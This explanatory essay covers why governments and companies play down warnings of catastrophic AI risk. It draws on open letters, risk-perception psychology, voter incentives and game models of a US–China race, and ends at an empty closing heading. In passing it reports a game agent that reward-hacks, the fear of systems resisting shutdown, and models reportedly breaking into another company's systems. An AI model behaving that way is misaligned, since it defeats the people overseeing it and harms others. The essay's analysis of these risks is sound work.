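# Why governments and companies play down warnings of catastrophic AI risk, and how attitudes change

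## What are the warnings, and what counts as downplaying them?

Since the 1950s, some leading computer experts have warned that machines could escape human control. Over the past decade that warning has grown into a public campaign. Researchers, company executives and politicians now say that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill people on a mass scale or leave humanity unable to direct its own future. Some officials dismiss the warnings as speculation, others say there are more pressing problems, and several executives repeat the warnings while their companies build the systems they warn about. Experts still disagree about whether the warnings are right.

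### The risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. The two main ways this could happen are that people use AI to do such harm on purpose, or that developers lose control of a system that then acts against their intentions.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) illustrates the misuse route with a 2022 experiment. Researchers took an AI system that designed non-toxic drug molecules and changed its scoring to reward toxicity. Within six hours it had designed 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. Someone would still have had to make them, but AI may help with that too. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and equipment to create new pathogens, and expect AI assistants to multiply that number.

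Loss of control starts from a more mundane problem. Developers train a system to score well on a target that is rarely quite what they want. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) describes an AI agent that developers trained to collect points in a racing game. It learned to go round in circles picking up points and never finished the race. This is harmless in a game, but the fear is that a far more capable system would pursue a mistaken target in the real world and resist being switched off because that would keep it from the target.

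Hendrycks and colleagues also list organisational accidents and competition between developers as sources of risk. Both make the two routes above more likely, since a company in a hurry may release a model that terrorists can misuse or that the company does not know how to control.

Much of the public argument is about "existential" risk, which is narrower than catastrophic risk because it covers only catastrophes from which humanity could never recover, such as extinction. Even if extinction is far-fetched, a smaller catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic that kills ten million people, might not be.

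Two more terms come up constantly. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Policy writers often draw the line by computing power. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), frontier systems are those that need a training run larger than any yet carried out, which at the time meant about 10^26 arithmetic operations. The line moves as the models grow. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, a definition that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. (Since September 2026 the US administration has used "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, which is a different thing.)

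### The warnings

Turing said in a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that machines might act too fast for people to understand them in time to stop them. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Organised warnings, which people signed and which made a request, came half a century later.

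- 2014–15: The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and, in a line that *Mocking AI Panic* quotes, "might also be the last". Bostrom made the long version of the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In January 2015 Hawking, Elon Musk and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter that asked for research into keeping AI safe and controllable.
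- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published a letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Russell, Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field.
- May 2023: Hundreds of experts and executives signed a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. It put "the risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. It named no measure that anyone should take.
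- October 2025: The Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signers on the first day, from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The organisers, in Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, soon reported almost 65,000.
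- July 2026: More than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development.

It matters which warning someone is said to be downplaying, because the requests differ a great deal. A person could reasonably reject the March 2023 call for a six-month pause and still sign the one-sentence statement that May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did roughly that.

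People who build the technology signed the 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because competition keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone, they asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the companies want such tools to give them a neutral, government-backed way to verify that a slowdown is happening, and the same rules for every company at the same time.

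The employees did not ask anyone to slow down now, but some of the coverage did not make this clear. The headline of Gold (2026), *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, is stronger than the text they signed.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google DeepMind's head of safety. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the effort, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies; Meta declined to comment to Gold, and Google did not immediately reply. The letter had 1,171 signers on 29 July and 1,324 a few days later, when Simon Willison recorded the count. An employee letter in 2024 had 13 signers, six of whom withheld their names, according to The Hill. Some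 employees were still cautious in 2026. In a copy of the list from the first day, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, counted 267 anonymous signers out of 1,134.

Only a small share of employees at the leading labs appear to have signed the letter, though senior people are heavily over-represented among those who did. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces a rough tally, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's signed. He noticed hardly anyone from Musk's xAI. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or just not seen the letter.

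The signers also disagree. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that the world must coordinate to slow, while a colleague who also signed said he was not in favour of stopping. The wording allowed for both views. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the letter was itself "softpedaling". He wrote that experts argue over whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, while the letter opens with the statement that a better future "is not guaranteed". Mowshowitz agreed that the letter understates the danger but thought the vague wording was worth it for the people it persuaded to sign. If they are right, some of the toning down happens before a warning reaches a government.

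The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems. Executives of frontier developers followed with their own essays in September and November.

### Five responses

People who decline to take a warning at face value do quite different things, and critics tend to lump these together.

Some deny the danger outright. In 1960, Wiener complained that many people "pooh-poohed the dangers" because they reasoned that a machine can only give back what someone has put into it, and so must always stay under human command. President Trump's "hoax" remarks may be a recent case, depending on what he meant to reject.

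Others accept that the danger is possible but think it unlikely. In a July 2025 Brookings commentary, for example, the commentator granted that superintelligence could be extremely risky but thought the potential for developing it "seems remote". Postponing is a claim about timing. The AI researcher Andrew Ng reportedly said in 2015 that worrying about existential risk from AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. People can also put another concern in the danger's place without a firm view on its probability or timing. The Brookings commentator did this too, advising policymakers and researchers to give most of their time to "more urgent AI risks". That short piece contains three of the five responses, which helps explain why people confuse them.

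The last response is to accept the warning in words and carry on. Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 and told Fox News that year that AI could lead to "civilization destruction", as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) recalls. In the same year he launched xAI, which trains frontier models. (A defender could say that building a safer system was his way of acting.)

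The five are worth keeping apart because different evidence bears on each. A demonstration that an AI system can work against its makers' wishes counts against outright denial, but does little to persuade someone who thinks dangerous systems are forty years away. Evidence of faster progress weakens that estimate. Neither finding is likely to change the behavior of someone who already accepts the warnings and keeps building, so the useful questions about that person concern money, rivals and rules.

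### When is it downplaying?

To downplay a warning is to treat it, by any of these five means, as less serious than the people who gave it do. In ordinary speech the word also implies that the warning deserved to be taken more seriously, which has to be argued case by case because warnings can be wrong. In 1993 the computer scientist Vernor Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence. Thirty years later they had GPT-4 but not that technology, so people who dismissed his prediction were right at least about the date.

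The Brookings commentary is a harder case. It argued that there was "plenty of time" because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave some support for doubting rapid progress, since 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. A year later, the commentary's claim looked weak. By June 2026, as Nolan reports, Anthropic was saying that its Claude models wrote the large majority of the code merged into its own codebase, and in July *Pacing the Frontier* described companies that believed they could be close to automating the research itself. Companies have reasons to exaggerate what their products can do, and writing code is only part of research. Even so, the argument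 that there is "plenty of time" has lost most of its support. The commentary's advice to put other AI harms first is a separate matter, which depends on how bad those harms are and how long it takes to prepare for a catastrophe.

### Concern, salience and elites

Public opinion research distinguishes between concern and salience, which matters for claims that "the public is worried". Concern is how worried people say they are when a pollster asks. Salience is how much an issue weighs in their attention and their votes when nobody has brought it up. In a September 2026 poll that AP reports, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". This measures concern, so a senator can't tell from it whether any of those people would vote differently because of AI, and plenty of them may vote on prices or immigration.

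Asking people how important an issue is does not avoid this problem. The Future of Life Institute cited polling in which nearly 70% of US voters called oversight of AI companies extremely or very important, but the pollster had raised the subject. To measure salience, pollsters usually ask people to name the country's biggest problem without offering a list, or to rank AI against other issues.

Elites are the people whose views carry unusual weight in decisions: officials, legislators, executives, leading researchers and prominent commentators. The word doesn't imply that they deserve that weight. Nor are they a single bloc, since both Bannon and Susan Rice, a national security adviser under President Obama, signed the October 2025 statement. Most of the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are not elites in this sense, though the chief scientists and chief executives among them are.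 Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how co-founders and chief scientists of the leading companies now champion a campaign that AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres once led.

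## Why is an unprecedented catastrophe hard to take seriously?

Psychologists have been studying how people judge dangers since the 1970s, and writers on AI often use their findings to explain why people don't take warnings of catastrophe seriously. Some of these findings are supported by decades of repeated surveys, others by a single online experiment. The best-established finding gives reason to expect more alarm about AI rather than less.

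### Dread and unfamiliarity

From 1978 the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and their colleagues asked groups of Americans, including students and members of the League of Women Voters, to rate how risky 30 activities and technologies were and to score them on characteristics such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether scientists understand it. Two dimensions accounted for most of the variation in these scores. The first, dread, covers how catastrophic, deadly and uncontrollable a hazard feels. The second, usually called "unknown risk", covers how new and poorly understood it is, and whether its effects are hidden or delayed.

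Ratings of dread and deadliness predicted almost perfectly how risky people said something was. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic, while X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, bothered them far less. People gave these ratings years before Chernobyl, so they can evidently dread a kind of disaster they have never seen.

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes AI as a textbook case of a hazard that feels new and hard to control, both of which tend to raise perceived risk. But a survey of 300 Italian workers in April 2025 found that they rated its overall risk fairly low. For *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues asked the workers to rate seven digital hazards on seven-point scales. Generative AI was the least familiar, scoring 4.50 for unknown risk, followed by sharing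 personal information on social media at 3.56. Its dread score of 4.39 was close to that of phishing. Yet the workers rated its overall risk at only 3.94, compared with 6.14 for phishing, and rated only ordinary web browsing as safer. Workers who dreaded AI more also tended to rate it as riskier (a correlation of 0.47), but how unfamiliar they found it had almost no relation to how risky they thought it was (−0.05).

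The questionnaire, however, defined generative AI as tools that produce text, images and video, such as ChatGPT. Someone can sensibly think a chatbot is less dangerous than phishing and still fear superintelligence, so these scores are weak evidence of how people see a catastrophe.

The two-dimension model is the most thoroughly repeated result in this field. A repeat in 1987 gave similar results. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) ran the original study again in *What makes risk acceptable?*, and *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* describes a further attempt with 24 activities, including some newer worries. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) found a weakness in the model. Dread and unfamiliarity held up as separate dimensions, but for half of the hazards, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third. That matters for AI because many of the warnings are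 about control.

### Judging by remembered examples

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five appear more often as the third letter, but words that begin with K are easier to think of, and 105 people said that most of the five appear more often as the first.

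Nobody can remember an AI catastrophe, and people tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall examples, a habit called the availability heuristic. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) recounts the argument that this habit leads people to neglect new kinds of risk, and also very large disasters, because these are rare. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) describes a related mistake that a careful analyst could also make, which is to estimate the probability of human extinction by counting past cases. The count will always be zero, because nobody would survive an extinction to record it.

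Most people give a number above zero when researchers ask them how likely human extinction is. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed Americans and Chinese between 2022 and 2024 for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. The median estimate of the chance of extinction within about a century was 5% among the Americans and 15% among the Chinese, and roughly three quarters of respondents in each country said 1% or more. A survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk produced a median of 6% for this century.

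These answers are only rough evidence of what people believe. In an older survey, only 3.1% of people put human extinction within 100 years, and someone who answers "5%" may just mean "unlikely". The questions also covered extinction from any cause, including nuclear war, which people can easily picture. Availability may still reduce their fear of AI in particular, but it has not stopped them from treating extinction as a real possibility.

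### Insensitivity to scale

Concern grows much more slowly than the number of victims. In an experiment from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was about $80 for 2,000 birds and $88 for 200,000.

Coleman and colleagues looked for the same blindness in judgements about extinction. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely the death of everyone on Earth this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. Participants who were asked this question first gave a median answer of 20%. The rest first answered the same question about a city of one million people, and their median answer for humanity was 9.5%. So people do respond to the size of the stakes once they have something smaller to compare them with.

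The city question made no measurable difference to what participants wanted done. They also weighed preventing extinction against healthcare, education, homelessness and two other current issues, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction). The average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

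In another experiment, participants learned to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. After 10 to 15 minutes of training, 85% of them solved at least two of three practice problems. The trained group had the same priorities as people who had no training, and gave a lower median estimate of the chance of extinction (5% against 12%). This result is discouraging for campaigners who hope to persuade people with the arithmetic of small risks and enormous stakes.

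People's answers about their priorities may depend a good deal on which questions come first. In Coleman and colleagues' second experiment, the untrained group averaged −0.68, compared with 0.54 on the same scale two months earlier, also among Americans recruited online. That gap is far bigger than the change either intervention caused, which gives some reason to doubt the researchers' suggestion that people's priorities may be fairly fixed.

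### Is extinction worse than near-extinction?

The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a thought experiment, which Schubert and colleagues turned into a survey. They asked people to compare three outcomes:

- no catastrophe
- a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population
- a catastrophe that immediately kills everyone.

Most people rank no catastrophe as best, one that kills 80% of people as worse, and one that kills everyone as worst. The researchers asked people who gave this ranking which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. Someone who counts deaths will pick the first difference, because it involves four times as many deaths as the second. The second difference will seem greater to someone who thinks mainly of the future, because humanity can recover from losing 80% of its people but not from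 losing them all. Parfit held this latter view, on which extinction is "uniquely bad", but expected most people to disagree.

He was right about most people. Only 23% of the British participants thought that the step to extinction was the greater. The researchers gave other groups altered versions of the question to find out why. One version was about zebras, and another was about a catastrophe that left people sterile instead of killing them. The researchers expected both changes to make participants think less about immediate suffering. A third version reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences. In the last, humanity would have a future without war, crime or depression if it survived. The table shows the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

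| Version of the question | UK public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The main result therefore held in two samples of the general public as well as among students, though the same team ran all three studies. The exception was the sterility version, whose effect in the US fell just short of statistical significance. Schubert and colleagues also asked the unprompted question to a small group of people who already called reducing existential risk their most important cause. Of the 28 who ranked the outcomes in the usual order, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. They may have taken up the cause because they already held this view, or they may have learned it from the people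 around them.

This finding probably explains less about why people play down AI risk than its frequent citation suggests. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, 78% called extinction bad, and on average they rated the need to prevent it at 6 out of 7. The study's participants thought that killing 80% of humanity was already most of the way to the worst thing that could happen. A campaigner who talks about trillions of future lives will fail to persuade many of these people, but can warn them of an engineered pandemic without needing them to care about the distant future.

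Psychologists also have not shown that the majority is mistaken. Schubert and colleagues found that people who did better on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, and they think more reflection might change minds. That is possible, but the prompts that changed people's views most also included instructions on what to consider, and one included the promise of a near-perfect future. How much the loss of future people matters is a moral question that philosophers still debate.

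### A limited pool of worry

The Brookings commentator advised policymakers to spend their time on "more urgent AI risks". Some critics go further and complain that talk of extinction uses up concern the public would otherwise have for bias, fraud or lost jobs. Their complaint relies on the idea of a "finite pool of worry", which the psychologist Elke Weber popularised in research on climate change. Her evidence included farmers in Argentina who, between two surveys, became more worried about the climate and less worried about politics, though the political risks had not changed. The farmers' answers are suggestive, but they come from one group of people and do not concern technology.

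Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether apocalyptic warnings about AI make people less alert to the harm it does today. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in April 2025, participants who read such warnings remained just as alert to present harm. The experiments measured reactions soon after reading, so they can't rule out that years of headlines about extinction would gradually dull people's concern.

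Surveys suggest that people who worry a lot about one AI risk, such as job losses, tend to worry about the others too. When Clearer Thinking, a group that publishes psychology research for a general audience, asked people about 16 concerns over AI, one dominant factor lay behind the answers. This is weaker evidence than the Zurich experiments, because it compares different people. Anxious people could have a bigger pool of worry than calm people and still have to divide it among risks.

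### People with a stake in the technology

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether you like the conclusion it supports. In 2013 the law professor Dan Kahan gave Americans a short reasoning test. He told some of them that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and told others that people who doubt climate change do. Liberals and conservatives both thought better of the test when they were told that their own side scored higher. The bias was strongest among those who had scored well, so being good at reasoning offers little protection against it.

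This could plausibly affect an engineer with stock options or a minister who has promised growth from AI, but direct tests on such people are hard to find, so the argument relies on indirect evidence. For example, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) notes that people who find a technology useful tend to see it as safe, a pattern found across many technologies. AI developers have good reason to find AI useful, so they could underrate its danger without being dishonest.

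Carbone and colleagues found something similar among information technology (IT) workers. They asked people to compare their own risk from cyber threats with that of others of the same age and expertise, on a scale from −2 (much less at risk) to +2 (much more). IT workers averaged −1.12 and everyone else −0.56. Both groups thought they were safer than their peers, which can't be true on average, and IT workers thought so more strongly. IT workers did take more precautions, so some of their confidence may be justified. The question was also about being hacked, which is a very different risk from losing control of an AI system.

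A simple theory of motivated reasoning doesn't explain why the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* warned about frontier AI when their salaries depend on it. Motivated reasoning can also favour a warning, since a safety researcher's funding and reputation depend on other people believing that the danger is real. Such incentives, like an engineer's stock options, are a reason to check someone's argument but don't prove it wrong.

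### Worried people, inactive governments

These habits of mind don't seem enough to explain official inaction, since large majorities tell pollsters that they worry about AI. People also say they want more done about extinction risk in general. In one of the American surveys by Coleman and colleagues, the median participant thought the world spends 2% of its income on reducing that risk and should spend 11%. Of the same 185 people, 92% believed humanity could lower it. In a later survey, participants rated governments as more able to do so than companies, charities or individuals.

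The survey respondents didn't have to give anything up to express concern. When the question stood alone, 63% agreed that preventing extinction should be society's highest priority. When another group ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. This again shows the difference between concern and salience, and psychology still helps explain why the risk is hard to take seriously. Voters who worry about AI but care more about hospitals are unlikely to punish a government that does nothing about AI.

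That explains why officials face little pressure, but not what they do when they see the danger themselves. In 2019 and 2020 Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, among them civil servants from the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. The researchers found their first interviewees through trusted contacts, so the group may have been more thoughtful about catastrophes than most officials. Even so, interviewees expressed doubts about existing policy throughout, and several said that governments tend to act only after a disaster. One who wrote AI policy could not say how governments would respond if an international crisis involving AI began that day.

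## Why do governments wait even when officials accept the danger?

Officials seldom explain in public why they haven't acted on a danger they acknowledge. The 16 policymakers and advisers whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed spoke under pseudonyms, and much of what they described was ordinary office life, with tight budgets, full schedules, rival departments and the fear of looking foolish. Voters and foreign competitors give officials further reasons to wait.

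### What officials say gets in the way

The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes. The interviewees included civil servants and people from companies and campaign groups, and not all of them dealt directly with catastrophes in their jobs. Nathan and Hyams asked about the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well current policy handles them, and what prevents better policy. They labelled the recurring ideas in the transcripts and grouped the labels into four themes, rather than testing a hypothesis.

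The label "scepticism" covers the interviewees' doubts about existing policy, and "realism" covers their remarks about power, money and competition between states. "Influence" covers what a single official can still achieve, and "governance outside government" covers the hope several interviewees placed in scientists, funders and companies.

The realists often talked about incentives. A senior epidemiologist said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because governments treat emergencies as unpredictable and exceptional. According to an international civil servant, staff at bodies such as the World Health Organization have little incentive to look at risk at all, and respond instead to mandates from member states, the news cycle and competing agencies.

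A former government researcher thought that lack of time mattered as much as bad incentives, and compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs". A lawmaker who is short of time might welcome a ready-made proposal, while one with bad incentives would still turn it down. One interviewee had success with a ready-made proposal when he persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress to change a few words in a directive, which released a significant amount of money for ethics research. He said the member neither cared about the subject nor understood it.

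Officials also lack words for the problem. One interviewee explained that if a health ministry asks the treasury for money for "preparedness", the treasury will ask what that means and what return it will get, and there is no standard answer. When asked about future threats, a UK research-policy official soon turned to the practical lessons of Covid-19, and Nathan and Hyams saw the same shift in several interviews. Focusing on practical lessons is sensible for people who have to get things done, but it favours problems that already have a budget line.

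The researchers then sorted the obstacles and openings into three levels, a scheme they took from research on climate policy.

| Level | Obstacles | Openings |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Nothing new | Personal initiative, help for non-governmental organisations |
| Organisational | Short-term incentives, missing policy language, inertia, topics that fall between the cracks | Better policy language, momentum for reform |
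| Societal | Economic and strategic competition | None listed |

The last cell is empty because Nathan and Hyams assume that any change has to start with a person or an institution. The interviews may have added "nothing new" about individual psychology because earlier writers had already blamed it, and because people describing their own workplace will probably notice its budget rules sooner than their own blind spots. The interviews therefore don't show that the habits of mind described in the previous section are unimportant among officials.

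Nathan and Hyams don't claim that their 16 interviewees represent policymakers in general. Much of the most vivid material is about pandemics, and the interviews ended about two years before ChatGPT appeared. The interviews are good evidence of the kinds of obstacle that exist, but we can learn little from them about how common each one is.

### Do voters reward precautions?

Natural disasters offer a better test of electoral incentives because they happen often enough for statistical comparison. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in US counties with their presidential votes in the five elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government spent more on relief. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's vote share by about 0.77 percentage points, and nationally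 the party gained roughly one vote for every $27,000 spent on relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had no measurable effect on the vote.

Preparedness was nevertheless the better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it reduced damage by $7.37 within a single four-year election cycle and by about $15 in total. These are averages for past projects, and the next project would probably save less per dollar. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, nearly 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

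Voters ignored disaster preparedness even when a project started and finished within one presidential term, so governments don't seem to wait only because the benefits arrive after a politician has left office. Who got the money seemed to matter. Relief that went straight to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, won votes, while relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, did not. If that pattern carries over to AI, funding safety testing is unlikely to win votes, because the money doesn't go directly to individuals.

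*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the idea that voters don't care about disaster prevention. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. The survey also described hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Spending on prevention increased support for a governor 3.3 times as much as spending on relief did.

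The two results are compatible, because Healy and Malhotra measured votes and Gilens and colleagues measured preferences. The survey told people what the governor had spent, whereas a real governor has to get voters to notice the spending, which is easier after a hurricane than before one. Gilens and colleagues also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention. They found that voters approved 82% of the 11 disaster prevention referendums that state legislatures had put on general election ballots, compared with 75% of such referendums on all subjects. The gap is meaningless with only 11 cases, but the approvals do suggest that people will pay for prevention when asked directly.

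So a politician who expects no reward for a precaution may be wrong about what voters want and right about what they will notice.

### The official's arithmetic

An invented example shows how a well-informed official could turn down a precaution that is clearly worth having.

Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a precaution would halve that chance. Over a four-year term, the precaution would lower the probability of at least one catastrophe from 3.94% to 1.99%, or by 1.95 percentage points. Suppose also that an official would lose 1 unit of political support by taking the precaution, perhaps because companies lobby against it, and 20 units if a catastrophe happened during the term. The precaution would reduce the official's expected loss from a catastrophe by 20 × 0.0195, or about 0.4 units. That is less than the 1 unit lost by acting, so an official who considered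 only political support would wait.

Now suppose the catastrophe would cost society 1,000 units. The same precaution saves society about 19.5.

Everyone in this example accepts the danger and gets its probability right. The official would take the precaution if voters punished a catastrophe with a loss of more than 51 units instead of 20, if the precaution cost less than 0.4, or if the estimated annual chance of catastrophe were above about 2.7%. Two officials who both accept the danger could therefore reasonably act differently if one puts the annual chance at 1% and the other at 3%.

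The example leaves out conscience, reputation and everything that happens after the next election, all of which real officials care about to some degree. It also depends on voters surviving to punish the official. The very worst outcomes would carry no electoral penalty, so the official would have only other motives for preventing them.

### The race with China

One of Nathan and Hyams' interviewees, who ran a non-governmental organisation, pointed out that if one country regulates a technology, businesses may move to another. In the US, the worry is now less that companies will leave than that China will develop advanced AI first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give several examples in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme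 like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the choice as a game between two states, each of which can race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races takes the lead if its rival pauses and avoids giving the lead away if its rival races, so racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, even though both might prefer that neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited the Chinese company Alibaba as evidence that China would carry on alone. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

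The usual reply is that both sides lose if control fails. A simplified version of the game, with invented payoffs, shows when that reply holds. Winning the race is worth 1 and losing it 0. If one or both countries race, there is a 15% chance that humans lose control, the figure Roussel and colleagues use. If both pause, that risk disappears and each has an even chance of winning later. A country that races alone wins unless control fails. The table gives the average result for your country.

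| What happens | If losing control is as bad as winning is good | If it is five times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| You race, the rival pauses | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 |
| You pause, the rival races | −0.15 | −0.75 |

In the left-hand column, a government does best to race whatever its rival does, while in the right-hand column it does best to pause if the rival pauses and race only if the rival races. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this second situation a trust dilemma and argues that the racers' own assumptions lead to it. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a race also makes war between great powers and loss of control more likely.

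One game becomes the other when losing control is about 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. Anyone who thinks losing control could mean extinction should rate it as far worse than that. But this threshold assumes the 15% chance. If the chance were 1%, losing control would have to be 49 times as bad. Much of the disagreement over racing is therefore about how likely a catastrophe is, and an official who cites China while claiming to take the danger seriously may be assuming a low probability.

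Even in the right-hand column, pausing while the rival races is the worst outcome, which is awkward for people who want the US to stop by itself. The reply supports a joint pause that each side can check, but not a unilateral one. This is close to what the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for. Roussel and colleagues' full model does include cases where the danger is so great that a country should pause whatever its rival does, as well as one where the leader pauses and the country behind races on, hoping to overtake it. They concede that room for a moratorium currently looks limited, though they think it is growing as more people come to see the danger.

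Rendall and colleagues write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, American policy could provoke the race it is meant to win. Alibaba's plans show one company's ambition, which the Chinese state may or may not share. These papers don't independently confirm each other, since Leonard Dung co-wrote two of them. Two of the game model's seven authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 call for a ban, and the model has not been peer reviewed. None of this affects the arithmetic, but it is a reason to be careful with their view that perceptions are moving in favour of a pause.

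### The cost of sounding extreme

People who warn officials have to decide how much of the danger to describe. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes the top Democrat on a congressional committee, who was not named and who thought Coxon was wrong. The lawmaker said that people who arrive with "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility.

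A busy legislator can't check a forecast of human extinction, and many confident forecasts about AI have failed, so it is reasonable to discount such forecasts somewhat. But a rule of thumb like this one treats a claim as less credible the more alarming it is, when legislators should judge it by the claimant's reasons and track record. This was also only one lawmaker, and dozens of colleagues called for urgent action that same week.

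Nathan and Hyams' interviewees had met the same reaction years earlier. One said that talk of global catastrophe "scares" senior leaders and suggested using the term "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Another, who had left the civil service for a non-governmental organisation, looked forward to being able to tell a general that he worked on existential risk without being "looked at like I'm a doomsday prepper".

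Some campaigners respond by leaving the danger out of what they tell officials. The head of CeSIA, a French think tank that works on AI safety, describes a case in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). Around ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on AI, sent a joint submission to an international consultation. It named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because the organisations feared that officials would stop reading at the first one they disagreed with. CeSIA refused to sign, though it had removed the page about risks from its own website for similar reasons. The caution may well have kept officials willing to listen, but they could not have learned from the submission what the organisations feared most.

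### Whose job is it?

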